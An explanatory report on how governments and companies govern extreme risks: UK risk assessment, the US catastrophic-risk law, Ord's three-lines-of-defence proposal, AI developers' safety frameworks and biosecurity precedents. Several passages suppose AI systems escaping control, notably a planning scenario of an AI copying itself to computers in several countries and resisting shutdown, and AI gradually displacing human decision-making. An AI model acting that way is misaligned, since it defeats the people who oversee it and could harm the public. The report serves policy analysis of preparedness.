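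In June 2025, the UK Government marked the inquiry's first recommendation, for a simpler structure, as complete. The changes most relevant to extreme risks were less advanced. Departments were still writing single scenarios in 2026, at least 18 months after the inquiry advised against relying on them.

The outside checks are also weaker than the inquiry wanted. The inquiry asked for a permanent body with its own legal powers, but the Cabinet Office is instead convening panels of outside experts itself. The panels can still be frank, and their members need not share civil servants' assumptions. But the Cabinet Office runs the programme, the results may embarrass it, and a future government could end the panels without changing the law.

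The red team also looked only at whether the country could cope with the government's existing worst-case scenarios. This kind of test would miss a danger that officials had left off the list or described too mildly. Before 2020, for example, the scenario for a new infectious disease assumed 100 deaths, so a test could have found Britain fully prepared without considering a deadlier outbreak.

The UK Health Security Agency also uses a similar method for its own list of hazards (UKHSA, 2025). Agreement between the two assessments would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

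### An American law that asked for probabilities

The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Ord's definition of existential risk is broader, because it also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

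The law required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report expert estimates of these risks over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also called for such estimates for particular threats, where they were feasible and credible. The agencies also had to plan how to protect the health and safety of civilians after a catastrophe, and test that plan in an exercise.

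The 30-year period is an advantage over the British system. A risk that stayed at 0.2% every five years would amount to 1.2% over 30 years, and officials would also have to consider technologies that may not exist for another decade. However, the law requires a new assessment only every ten years. That is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI from before ChatGPT's release would have been out of date within months.

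Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the first assessment for the department. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. They reviewed the research on each threat and considered how likely the threat was, what its consequences could be, how the risk might change and how good the evidence was.

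They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. They found no such increase in the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Willis and colleagues at RAND declined to give a probability for the risk from AI because they thought too little was known about what future systems could do and how people would use them. They instead described ways AI could cause harm, including by making nuclear war or a pandemic more likely and by gradually replacing humans in making important decisions.

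The law allowed RAND's refusal, which avoids the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about but leaves Congress without help on how much to spend. RAND could have done more without claiming to know the probability, for example by calculating how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be to justify the cost of a particular safeguard.

### Can a grid show a likelihood that nobody knows?

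The British grid would be poorly suited to existential risks even if everyone agreed on their probabilities. The next table converts some of the earlier estimates to a five-year period, again assuming a constant rate.

| Estimate | Chance over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, unaligned AI: 1 in 10 per century | 0.5% | 2 |
| Domain experts, extinction from AI: 3% by 2100 | 0.2% | on the border of 1 and 2 |
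| Ord, engineered pandemics: 1 in 30 per century | 0.17% | 1 |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Ord, supervolcanic eruption: 1 in 10,000 per century | 0.0005% | 1 |
| Ord, asteroid or comet: 1 in 1,000,000 per century | 0.000005% | 1 |

Engineered pandemics and asteroids get the same score, although Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 30,000 times as likely. Most forecasters expect the danger from AI to grow, so a constant rate probably understates the difference between its current and later risk. Accounting for that growth would make today's five-year figure even lower.

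The impact scale has the same problem at its upper end. A long failure of the water supply and a pandemic that makes half the population ill both score 5, the maximum, so human extinction could score no higher. An asteroid that killed everyone would therefore share a square on the grid with an engineered pandemic that did the same, next to disasters from which the country would recover in a few years.

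It would help if the government divided the lowest likelihood band into steps of a factor of ten and added impact scores for disasters that kill a tenth of the population or prevent recovery. The scale would then clearly separate asteroid strikes from engineered pandemics.

Extra bands do not help when the likelihood itself is unknown. The study of accidental nuclear war that Rowe and Beard cite gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. Over five years, that is between 0.005% and 30%, which covers all five bands. An official who put the risk in the middle of the grid would hide how wide that range is.

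Using an average can also mislead. Suppose an official gives a 90% chance that a disaster has a five-year probability of 0.01%, and a 10% chance that the probability is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, which scores 2, but the official thinks the true score is either 1 or on the border of 3 and 4. A flood with a well-measured probability of 0.5% would also score 2, though more research would hardly change its score and might change the disaster's score a lot.

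Another difficulty is that the worst-case scenario excludes highly unlikely extremes. Marani and co-authors found an exponent of 0.71 for epidemics, which means that an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. If that pattern continues, the larger epidemic accounts for about twice as much expected harm as the smaller one, so excluding the extremes may leave most of the danger out of the assessment. Excluding them is still sensible when deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready, since no country can keep enough for the worst pandemic imaginable.

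The grid works well for the floods, storms and power cuts that take up much of the register. For AI and engineered pathogens, officials could publish a range of probabilities, explain its width, and leave the square blank. They were right not to invent a score for AI, but moving AI to a separate document has a drawback. The government tests its emergency capabilities against the worst-case scenarios for acute risks, so it may never test them against a danger that has no such scenario.

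A scenario can be useful without an estimate of its likelihood. Officials could describe an AI system that copies itself to computers in several countries, then ask who has the authority to shut down a data centre, how quickly that could happen and which essential services would stop. They could do this whether they put the chance at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Some of the necessary preparations may already exist, because the government prepares for consequences that many disasters share. A hospital needs the same generator whether a storm or an AI system has cut off its power, but shutting down the AI system would require different preparations.

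## What are the three lines of defence, and would they work for a government?

A government that has written a disaster scenario still needs someone to prepare for the disaster and someone else to check that the preparations would work. Banks divide such work using a standard system called the three lines of defence. In 2021, Ord proposed that the British government use the same system for extreme risks, his term for high-impact threats that could affect the whole world.

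### How companies use the model

The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as a bank's lending staff. The second line is the specialists in risk and compliance, who set common methods, monitor the lenders and question their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is managing risk as well as they claim. The table shows what each line should catch in a bank that lends to property developers.

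| Line | Role | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| First | Risk owners | A developer who will not be able to repay |
| Second | Risk oversight | Lenders who ignore warning signs because they earn a bonus on each loan, or who cannot see that every branch is lending to the same industry |
| Third | Independent audit | Risk specialists who rely on a bad model of property prices, or who have stopped challenging profitable branches |

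The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes a widely used version of the model. A governing body, usually the board of directors, sits above all three lines. It decides how much risk the organisation should accept, hires and fires the chief auditor, and can meet the chief auditor without managers present. Auditors may not make management decisions and should decline to review work they recently ran.

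Risk specialists are less independent. Their advice informs managers' decisions, so the IIA considers them "never fully independent from management", even if they report directly to the board. Responsibility for a risk stays with the people who take it, so a lender can't blame the risk team for failing to stop a bad loan.

The IIA revised the model in July 2020 and dropped the word "defense" from its name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection (IIA 2020). The new version describes the lines as roles rather than separate departments. Only the auditors have to stay separate, so one team, or even one person, can both take risks and oversee them. This flexibility helps small organisations, but it also means that some overseers will be checking their own work. The new version also covers the board in much more detail, a change that CPA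 Québec's *Corporate Governance* describes as significant.

### Ord's proposal

Ord wanted eight Risk Ownership Units, with two to six civil servants each, to manage extreme risks from day to day.

| Unit | Proposed home | Main work | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business and energy department | AI safety research, tracking progress in AI, hiring technical experts | 3 | £260,000 |
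| Biological security | Health department or the new National Institute for Health Protection | Biological weapons and defences against disease | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business and energy department or environment department | The chance of more than 6°C of warming | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | Keeping AI out of nuclear command, running exercises | 3 | £272,000 |
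| Electrical grid | Business and energy department or Cabinet Office | Storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks | 2 | £182,000 |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | Studies of AI, biosecurity and forecasting | 3 | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | The national risk assessment and long-term spending rules | 2 | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | Treaties and nuclear inspections | 2 | £172,000 |

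A Chief Risk Officer would oversee these units and the rest of government, with an Office for Risk Management of 11 people, including the officer. The officer could assign each risk to a minister, hold that minister to account for the response and check whether departments' plans were good enough. The office would also train officials and rate the country's vulnerability to each risk, based on how well existing safeguards work, how much of the threat comes from outside and how fast it would develop. Officials could do much of this without knowing how likely the disaster is, so this work would be useful for risks that are hard to place on the government's grid.

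The officer would report to both the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and the chair of a new Oversight Committee. Chief risk officers in companies often have two bosses in this way. Reporting to the chair as well would let the officer raise a concern even if the Cabinet Secretary wanted to drop it.

Independent audit would come from a National Extreme Risks Institute that is outside government and could raise its own money. Six of its 13 staff would be subject experts. The Institute would review how the government handles extreme risks and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose duties would include implementing them.

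Ord put the cost at £8.26 million. Of this, £4.12 million a year would pay for the three lines, and the other £4.14 million would fund the first changes the Chief Risk Officer made. His summary seems to treat the £4.14 million as a one-off cost, while the annexes list it as annual. Over ten years, the plan would cost about £45 million if that sum is a one-off and £83 million if it recurs. It probably recurs, because most of it would pay the salaries of people such as AI experts and a cybersecurity red team.

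Parts of the design fit the model badly. The head of the Institute would chair the Oversight Committee, and would therefore both supervise the Chief Risk Officer and audit the officer's work. The IIA lets auditors give advice but not make management decisions, and advice that the recipient has to follow is close to a decision. The Institute would later have to judge the results of its own recommendations. The risk management unit is an odd risk owner because it has no hazard of its own. Improving the national risk assessment is oversight work, and the unit might sit in the same secretariat as the Chief Risk Officer.

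### An engineered pathogen, from owner to auditor

Suppose new equipment makes it easier to build a dangerous virus from DNA that companies make to order. The Biological Security Unit would be responsible for noticing the danger. One of its six officials would deal with scientists and companies, and another might work full time on screening orders for dangerous sequences. The unit might propose that every British supplier screen its orders, and the health secretary would answer for the plan.

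One official in the Office for Risk Management would cover biosecurity. She could ask whether the plan applied to imported DNA, or to machines that let laboratories make their own. If the health department and the security services each thought a deliberate attack was the other's responsibility, the Chief Risk Officer could assign it to one minister. If that minister refused to close a gap in the plan, the Chief Risk Officer could take the matter to the Cabinet Secretary and the Oversight Committee.

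The Institute's biosecurity expert could then find out how many suppliers screen their orders, and whether the Office for Risk Management had followed up its objections. A department can truthfully report that it issued a rule on time even if half the suppliers ignore it.

However, the people meant to challenge the unit would be in a weak position. The Office's biosecurity official would be a Grade 7, one rank below the Grade 6 in charge of the unit she questioned. The Institute would also have only one biosecurity expert, so the unit's six specialists could easily overwhelm both critics with technical detail. Only the Chief Risk Officer would have the rank to insist, but would also have seven other units to watch. Two of those units, for research and risk management, would have no official in the Office assigned to them.

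### What happened to the proposal

*Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, differs slightly from the public version of the plan. It gives the oversight job to a Deputy National Security Adviser, who would also take charge of the National Security Risk Assessment. It adds that donors might contribute about £5 million and that around 20 experts were interested in leading or working for the new bodies. Private money would protect an auditor from ministers' budget cuts, but donors who favoured a particular risk could influence which risks it examined.

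*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) recommended the version with a Chief Risk Officer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the report in June 2021. In this proposal, the Institute would be accountable to Parliament and funded by an endowment. Its staff would have security clearance so that they could read confidential information. The report also suggested that a member of Parliament could chair the Oversight Committee, so that the Institute's head would not supervise the person she audits.

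They estimate that Covid-19 cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The three lines would cost £8.3 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that costly by about 1 in 36,000. But they would mostly find problems, and fixing those would cost extra. *Future Proof* separately proposes £35 million a year of free computing power for AI safety research and other beneficial uses, more than four times the cost of the three lines.

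The House of Lords committee that backed a Chief Risk Officer in 2021 agreed with only part of Ord's approach. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee wanted officials to rely less on forecasting separate risks and more on general preparedness. This preference doesn't fit well with a system that gives each risk its own unit.

By February 2022, Ord was asking for less. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which he co-wrote, leaves the risks with existing departments and omits the eight units. It recommends making one person accountable for risk management, in a role "akin to" a Chief Risk Officer. It also says that officials were already exploring the three lines model across Whitehall.

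The government's later reforms cover some of the same ground but follow a different design.

| Ord's proposal | Government's arrangement by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Specialist units own extreme risks | A lead department owns each risk, much as before 2021. The science department keeps its own register of AI risks, including loss of control. |
| One Chief Risk Officer oversees everything | A ministerial committee and a Cabinet Office directorate oversee the work. |
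| A permanent, independent Institute audits the government | The Cabinet Office convenes panels of outside experts itself. |
| The government rates its vulnerabilities | A red team examined the government's assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. |

The government kept departments as risk owners, gave central oversight to groups instead of one official, and did not create a permanent outside auditor. Most of the changes it did make followed the Covid-19 inquiry, which made criticisms similar to Ord's, so he may have had little influence on them.

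### The record in banking

Ord calls the model best practice in industry, but some of its users have been very critical of it. The harshest criticism is in the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013), which followed a scandal over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* quotes the main passage. The Commission thought the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks, blurred responsibility and diluted accountability. It also thought that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

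An extra check can do no good if it makes the people doing the first check less careful. Suppose a bank's lenders, working alone, catch 80% of bad loans. If the bank hires a risk team that catches half of the rest, only 10% get through. But if the lenders relax because they trust the risk team, and now catch only 60%, then 20% get through. That is as many as before, though the bank has paid for a second check and may believe it has halved its losses.

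Regulators responded to the Commission partly by making individuals responsible. The FCA (2013), Britain's financial regulator, summarised the Commission's finding that senior bankers had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions when things went wrong. The Commission wanted a new regime to make senior staff more accountable. This supports Ord's case for a single accountable official over a committee, but it also suggests that clear personal duties matter more than the number of lines of defence.

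Later evidence shows that the lines can still be hard to separate. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020), in *Blurred lines*, interviewed nine front-line staff and ten risk specialists at financial firms. Many of the front-line staff said they had managed risk the same way before their firms adopted the model, and that only the labels were new. The sample is small and includes no auditors, but the interviews show how a firm can adopt the model without changing much. A Risk.net article, *The three lines of defence*, reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank, Santander and other banks revised their versions, some by adding intermediate lines. Putting risk controllers among the front-line staff had been expensive and had left the first line top-heavy.

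Defenders of the model reply that banks rarely give it a proper try. The consultancy Oliver Wyman argues that its clients adopt the three lines but few managers trust them, and that this distrust is the main reason they fail. That may be true of some banks, but Oliver Wyman advises on the model and so has an interest in defending it, and any failure could be explained away as a lack of commitment. If the model works only when senior managers believe in it, a government also has to consider whether its ministers would believe in it.

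The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, gives a more balanced defence of the model. According to Burges Salmon's *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*, the board credits it with making firms pay attention to risk management and to checks and balances, but also lists isolated pockets of knowledge, duplicated work and disputes over who is accountable as problems. Most financial institutions used the model, so their failures show that having three lines is poor evidence that an organisation is safe, but not that the institutions would have done better without it.

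Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther respond to the worry that separate lines would create silos by arguing that the government's main problem is a lack of clear accountability, not of coordination, and that the Oversight Committee would bring the lines together. This is a reasonable response to the worry about silos, but it doesn't address the Commission's complaint that the lines themselves had made accountability less clear.

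### Does a government have a board?

A bank's Chief Risk Officer who loses an argument with the chief executive can go to the board, which can usually overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A British government has no close equivalent of this board. The Cabinet makes collective decisions, but its members run the departments responsible for managing the risks, so it resembles a company's management more than its board. Parliament can remove a government, but the governing party usually has a majority there. Neither body routinely decides how much existential risk the country should accept, a kind of decision the IIA expects a board to make.

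The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, chooses which areas of public spending to examine and reports the results to Parliament, according to the UK government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015). This shows that independent audit can work in government. *Future Proof* suggests widening the office's remit as a cheaper alternative to the Institute, but acknowledges that the office lacks expertise in extreme risks. The office also mainly judges whether spending gives good value, so it would have little to examine if a department spent nothing on a risk.

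The oversight role is harder to transfer. The Chief Risk Officer could complain to the Oversight Committee, but Ord's proposal does not give that committee the power to dismiss a minister or move money. The Institute for Government's *Accountability in modern government* (2018) describes conventions between ministers and officials that encourage secrecy, leave responsibilities unclear and divide them between departments. Publicly criticising a minister would go against those conventions. Ord accepts that the officer would need strong and vocal support from politicians. But an official who needs ministers' support to hold ministers to account could end up like the bank staff who lacked the status to object. A right to report directly to a parliamentary committee would give the officer some power that didn't depend on the Prime Minister's goodwill.

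Governments also fail for different reasons than lenders do. Lenders take too much risk because they profit from it, while a government department may neglect a risk because preparing for it takes time and money from more urgent work. In research after Covid-19, the Institute for Government found that departments struggled to give risks priority over daily pressures. It also found that central coordination was weak, and that there was so little outside scrutiny that usually only a crisis tested how prepared departments were. Someone whose whole job is to ask about neglected risks could help, even with limited powers.

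Auditors of extreme risks would still know less than auditors of a bank. A bank loses money on some loans every year, so its auditors can compare those losses with what the risk team predicted. An Institute auditing the plan for an engineered pandemic could check that the plan exists, officials have practised it and the supplies are in the warehouse, but it would have no record of past outcomes to compare with an estimate of 1 in 30 for the century.

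### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of defence that are easy to confuse with the three lines. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe. The lines in Ord's proposal instead describe who does the work and who checks it.

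An engineered virus released by terrorists has to get past all three lines of defence to cause extinction. DNA screening might prevent the attack. If it fails, the virus spreads from person to person in many small steps, so early detection and quick quarantine can still contain it. If it spreads worldwide anyway, isolated, self-sufficient communities might survive because nobody carries the virus to them. An asteroid large enough to darken the sky leaves almost no chance to respond once it hits, so people would have to deflect it or store food beforehand. A hostile AI system might look for survivors, which would make isolation less useful.

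Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The table uses invented figures for an engineered pathogen.

| Change | *c* | *g* | *e* | Probability of extinction |
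|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Prevention fails half as often | 10% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Response fails half as often | 20% | 25% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Resilience fails half as often | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All three | 10% | 25% | 0.5% | 1 in 8,000 |

Halving any of the three figures halves the total. Cutting *e* by half a percentage point therefore does as much good as cutting *g* by 25 points. An official comparing safeguards should ask which figure she can halve most cheaply, and not which one she can lower by the most percentage points. (Prevention still has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because it also spares the people who would die in a catastrophe that humanity survives.)

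With a large budget, spending on every layer is usually best, because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out. Suppose the first £1 billion spent on a layer halves its chance of failing, the second cuts what remains by a fifth, and the third by a tenth. Spending £3 billion on prevention alone would lower the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,800, while spending £1 billion on each layer would lower it to 1 in 8,000. A government with only £1 billion would get the same result from any layer. For the asteroid, money spent on response would be largely wasted.

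As with Carlsmith's premises, *g* and *e* have to be conditional on the earlier failures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that problems such as bad global governance can weaken several layers at once. If prevention has failed for that reason, the response will probably be worse than average too. Measures for one layer can also harm another. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment.

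The same multiplication would be wrong for owners, overseers and auditors, because an auditor's work makes people safer only if someone fixes the problems she finds. A Chief Risk Officer could still use the two frameworks together by asking who owns each layer of defence against each risk. In Ord's plan, the Biological Security Unit would work mainly on prevention and response. None of the eight units would focus mainly on helping survivors feed themselves and rebuild after a global catastrophe.

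## How do companies and researchers govern the risks of their own work?

The people who build AI systems or alter pathogens usually learn about a new danger before any official does, and they can stop the work sooner. Many also earn money or build careers from that work, which gives them a reason to judge it safe. Companies and scientists have tried several ways to govern themselves despite this conflict of interest.

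### Three lines inside an AI company

Ord designed his three lines of defence for a government. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the same model to companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

The people who develop AI form the first line of defense. Responsibility starts with the manager of a product or the senior researcher in charge of a project, and rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this final responsibility between executives, because each could then leave a risk to the other.

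Risk and compliance staff form the second line, under a Chief Risk Officer. In 2022 the big technology companies already had such staff, who worried mostly about lawsuits and reputation, but smaller AI laboratories usually had no risk team. Schuett would generally not give this role to a company's AI safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see risk management as their responsibility. Lawyers who only give advice belong to the second line, while those who must make sure the company obeys the law belong to the first.

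Internal auditors form the third line and report to the board. They might check whether the company follows its own rules, or hire a red team to look for dangers that others missed. Auditors at the big companies often neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller laboratories usually had no auditors.

Schuett expects this structure to reveal risks that nobody is managing, sometimes because no one has been made responsible for them or because two teams each assume the other is dealing with them. For example, a security team might protect the company's own computers while a product team checks what the AI tells customers, but neither would check whether the AI could break into somebody else's computers during a test. Auditors could also find safeguards that look adequate but are not, such as strict rules for releasing a model that do nothing to prevent its theft.

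The board would also benefit, because most of its members work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. They need someone inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. Schuett thinks outside auditors can add to that person's work but not replace it. They see the company only occasionally, may lack context, and may not get access to sensitive research.

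Schuett concedes that he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and that his own case for it relies on "abstract plausibility considerations". In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisations used the model, but that figure leaves out people who had never heard of it, and popularity is weak evidence that it reduces risk. The best evidence concerns only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units.

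He also reports the objection that people in the first line often gain more from profit than from caution. Risk specialists may see only what those people choose to show them. Restructuring the company does not reduce either problem unless the board also changes how it pays and promotes people.

### What Europe, the White House and Illinois ask for

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing a "systemic risk" because they could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk much as Schuett does.

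The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar structure. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Job | Schuett | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the risk | Product managers and research leads | Executives who run research or products | Internal controls during training and use |
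| Support and challenge | Risk and compliance staff | An executive who does not run research or products | An internal team that checks the controls |
| Independent checks | Internal audit, with outside help | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Oversight | The board | A board committee or another independent body | An independent board committee |

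The accord does not make internal audit a separate layer. Its internal team must check that the controls work and ensure that problems are fixed, so it may later have to judge fixes it oversaw. The board committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors", but a company could count this same team as its internal auditors.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. A company could have its controls audited by the firm that designed them, or agree on a scope so narrow that the report leaves out the main dangers. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these definitions. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, likewise notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor.

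In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each board committee would aim to meet by the later date. An auditor hired on time could therefore work for a month without agreed minimum standards to audit against.

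Illinois requires some AI developers to undergo audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, covers developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, they must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal compliance controls. California and New York have similar laws but do not require an audit. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, reports that the Illinois Act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

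| | Legal force | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | The company must show that it complies with the AI Act by other means. Breaking the Act can cost up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
| White House accord | None, though its signatories call it "morally binding" | Embarrassment, and perhaps a stricter law later |
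| Illinois Act | Binding | The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Illinois penalties are much smaller, and even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue, so publicity and lost customers may deter companies more.

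Illinois requires what Schuett calls a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises and obeys the law, but does not have to look for dangers the company overlooked. A developer with lax safety rules could therefore do well in the audit by following them.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide that a risk is too high

Both companies describe abilities that would make an AI system dangerous and call for stronger safeguards on systems that have them, but neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

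The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. A system reaches the "High" level if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High system and during development of a Critical one.

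Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses capability thresholds. One applied to systems that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

A system's abilities are easier to measure than the risk it poses. A company can test whether its system gives correct instructions for growing a virus. To estimate the chance of a resulting pandemic, it would also have to know how many people might try, how many would succeed and how quickly health officials would respond. Koessler and colleagues also favoured testing for abilities, but only after someone had set a limit on the risk. Without such a limit, outsiders can't tell what level of risk the company's threshold for those abilities allows.

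The tests can also be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. This was cautious, but the company had to use its own judgement to make a decision that was supposed to follow from the threshold.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its systems' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic says that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised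 instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its systems.

An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose that AI from a careful company would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, AI from its careless rival would have a 3% chance, and only the first AI completed poses a risk. If the careful company has a 70% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 1.6%. If it pauses and the rival wins as a result, the risk rises to 3%. But the pause might persuade everyone to slow down, which we can assume would cut the risk to 0.5%. In that case, pausing lowers the overall risk if it has more than a 56% chance of persuading them.

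The argument for continuing therefore depends on how much safer the company is, and on how others would respond if it stopped. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how both are judged. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a comparable exception, which let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

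### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and put it into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

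In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide whether the pause should end.

The scientists based their caution on a plausible mechanism for harm that they could not rule out. They were not responding to an accident, and they had very little data on whether altered bacteria could infect people or spread. A partial solution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Participants at the meeting agreed to let most work resume, with containment matched to the suspected danger, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Some prominent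 biologists, including James Watson, thought the restrictions unnecessary.

The agreement was not binding. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned much of it into conditions for its grants. Scientists who disagreed had to comply or risk losing their funding, but companies that took no federal money could ignore the rules. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments failed to reveal the feared hazards.

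The Asilomar conference dealt well with the risk of accidents, which scientists wanted to avoid anyway, but its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and their government later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

### Dangerous pathogens and mirror-image bacteria

American policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous has similarly relied on grants. After the dispute over altered influenza, officials replaced a funding pause with special reviews of risky proposals. In 2024 they announced a broader policy that would have required both institutions and funding agencies to assess such work.

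President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, overtook that policy. It directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to stop funding such work in certain foreign countries. ("Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) After a violation, a researcher's employer could lose its federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House's science office was supposed to produce the new policy within 120 days but missed the September 2025 deadline.

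The threat of losing five years of grants is severe for a university but doesn't affect a laboratory with private funds. To address this, the order asked officials for a strategy on research without federal money, including proposals for new laws if existing powers fell short. Separately, American law requires all laboratories, including privately funded ones, to register before they hold certain pathogens and toxins. This rule covers only listed agents, and a newly designed organism may not be on the list.

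Scientists have called for a ban on mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build their main components from only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

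They built their case from experiments on separate parts of the problem, since no mirror bacterium exists. Immune systems recognise and break down bacteria using molecules that fit ordinary proteins and sugars. Mirror proteins resist digestion by ordinary enzymes and tend to provoke only weak antibody responses. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror ones. Some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. This weakens what had been the strongest reason for hope, that mirror bacteria would starve because most food has the wrong handedness.

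Nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would grow inside an animal, so a worldwide catastrophe is far from certain. Adamala and her co-authors thought it would take at least a decade to create one. They recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the goal. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself, but gave it up. Her change of mind is persuasive because she had something to lose, though less than an AI company would lose by abandoning its main product.

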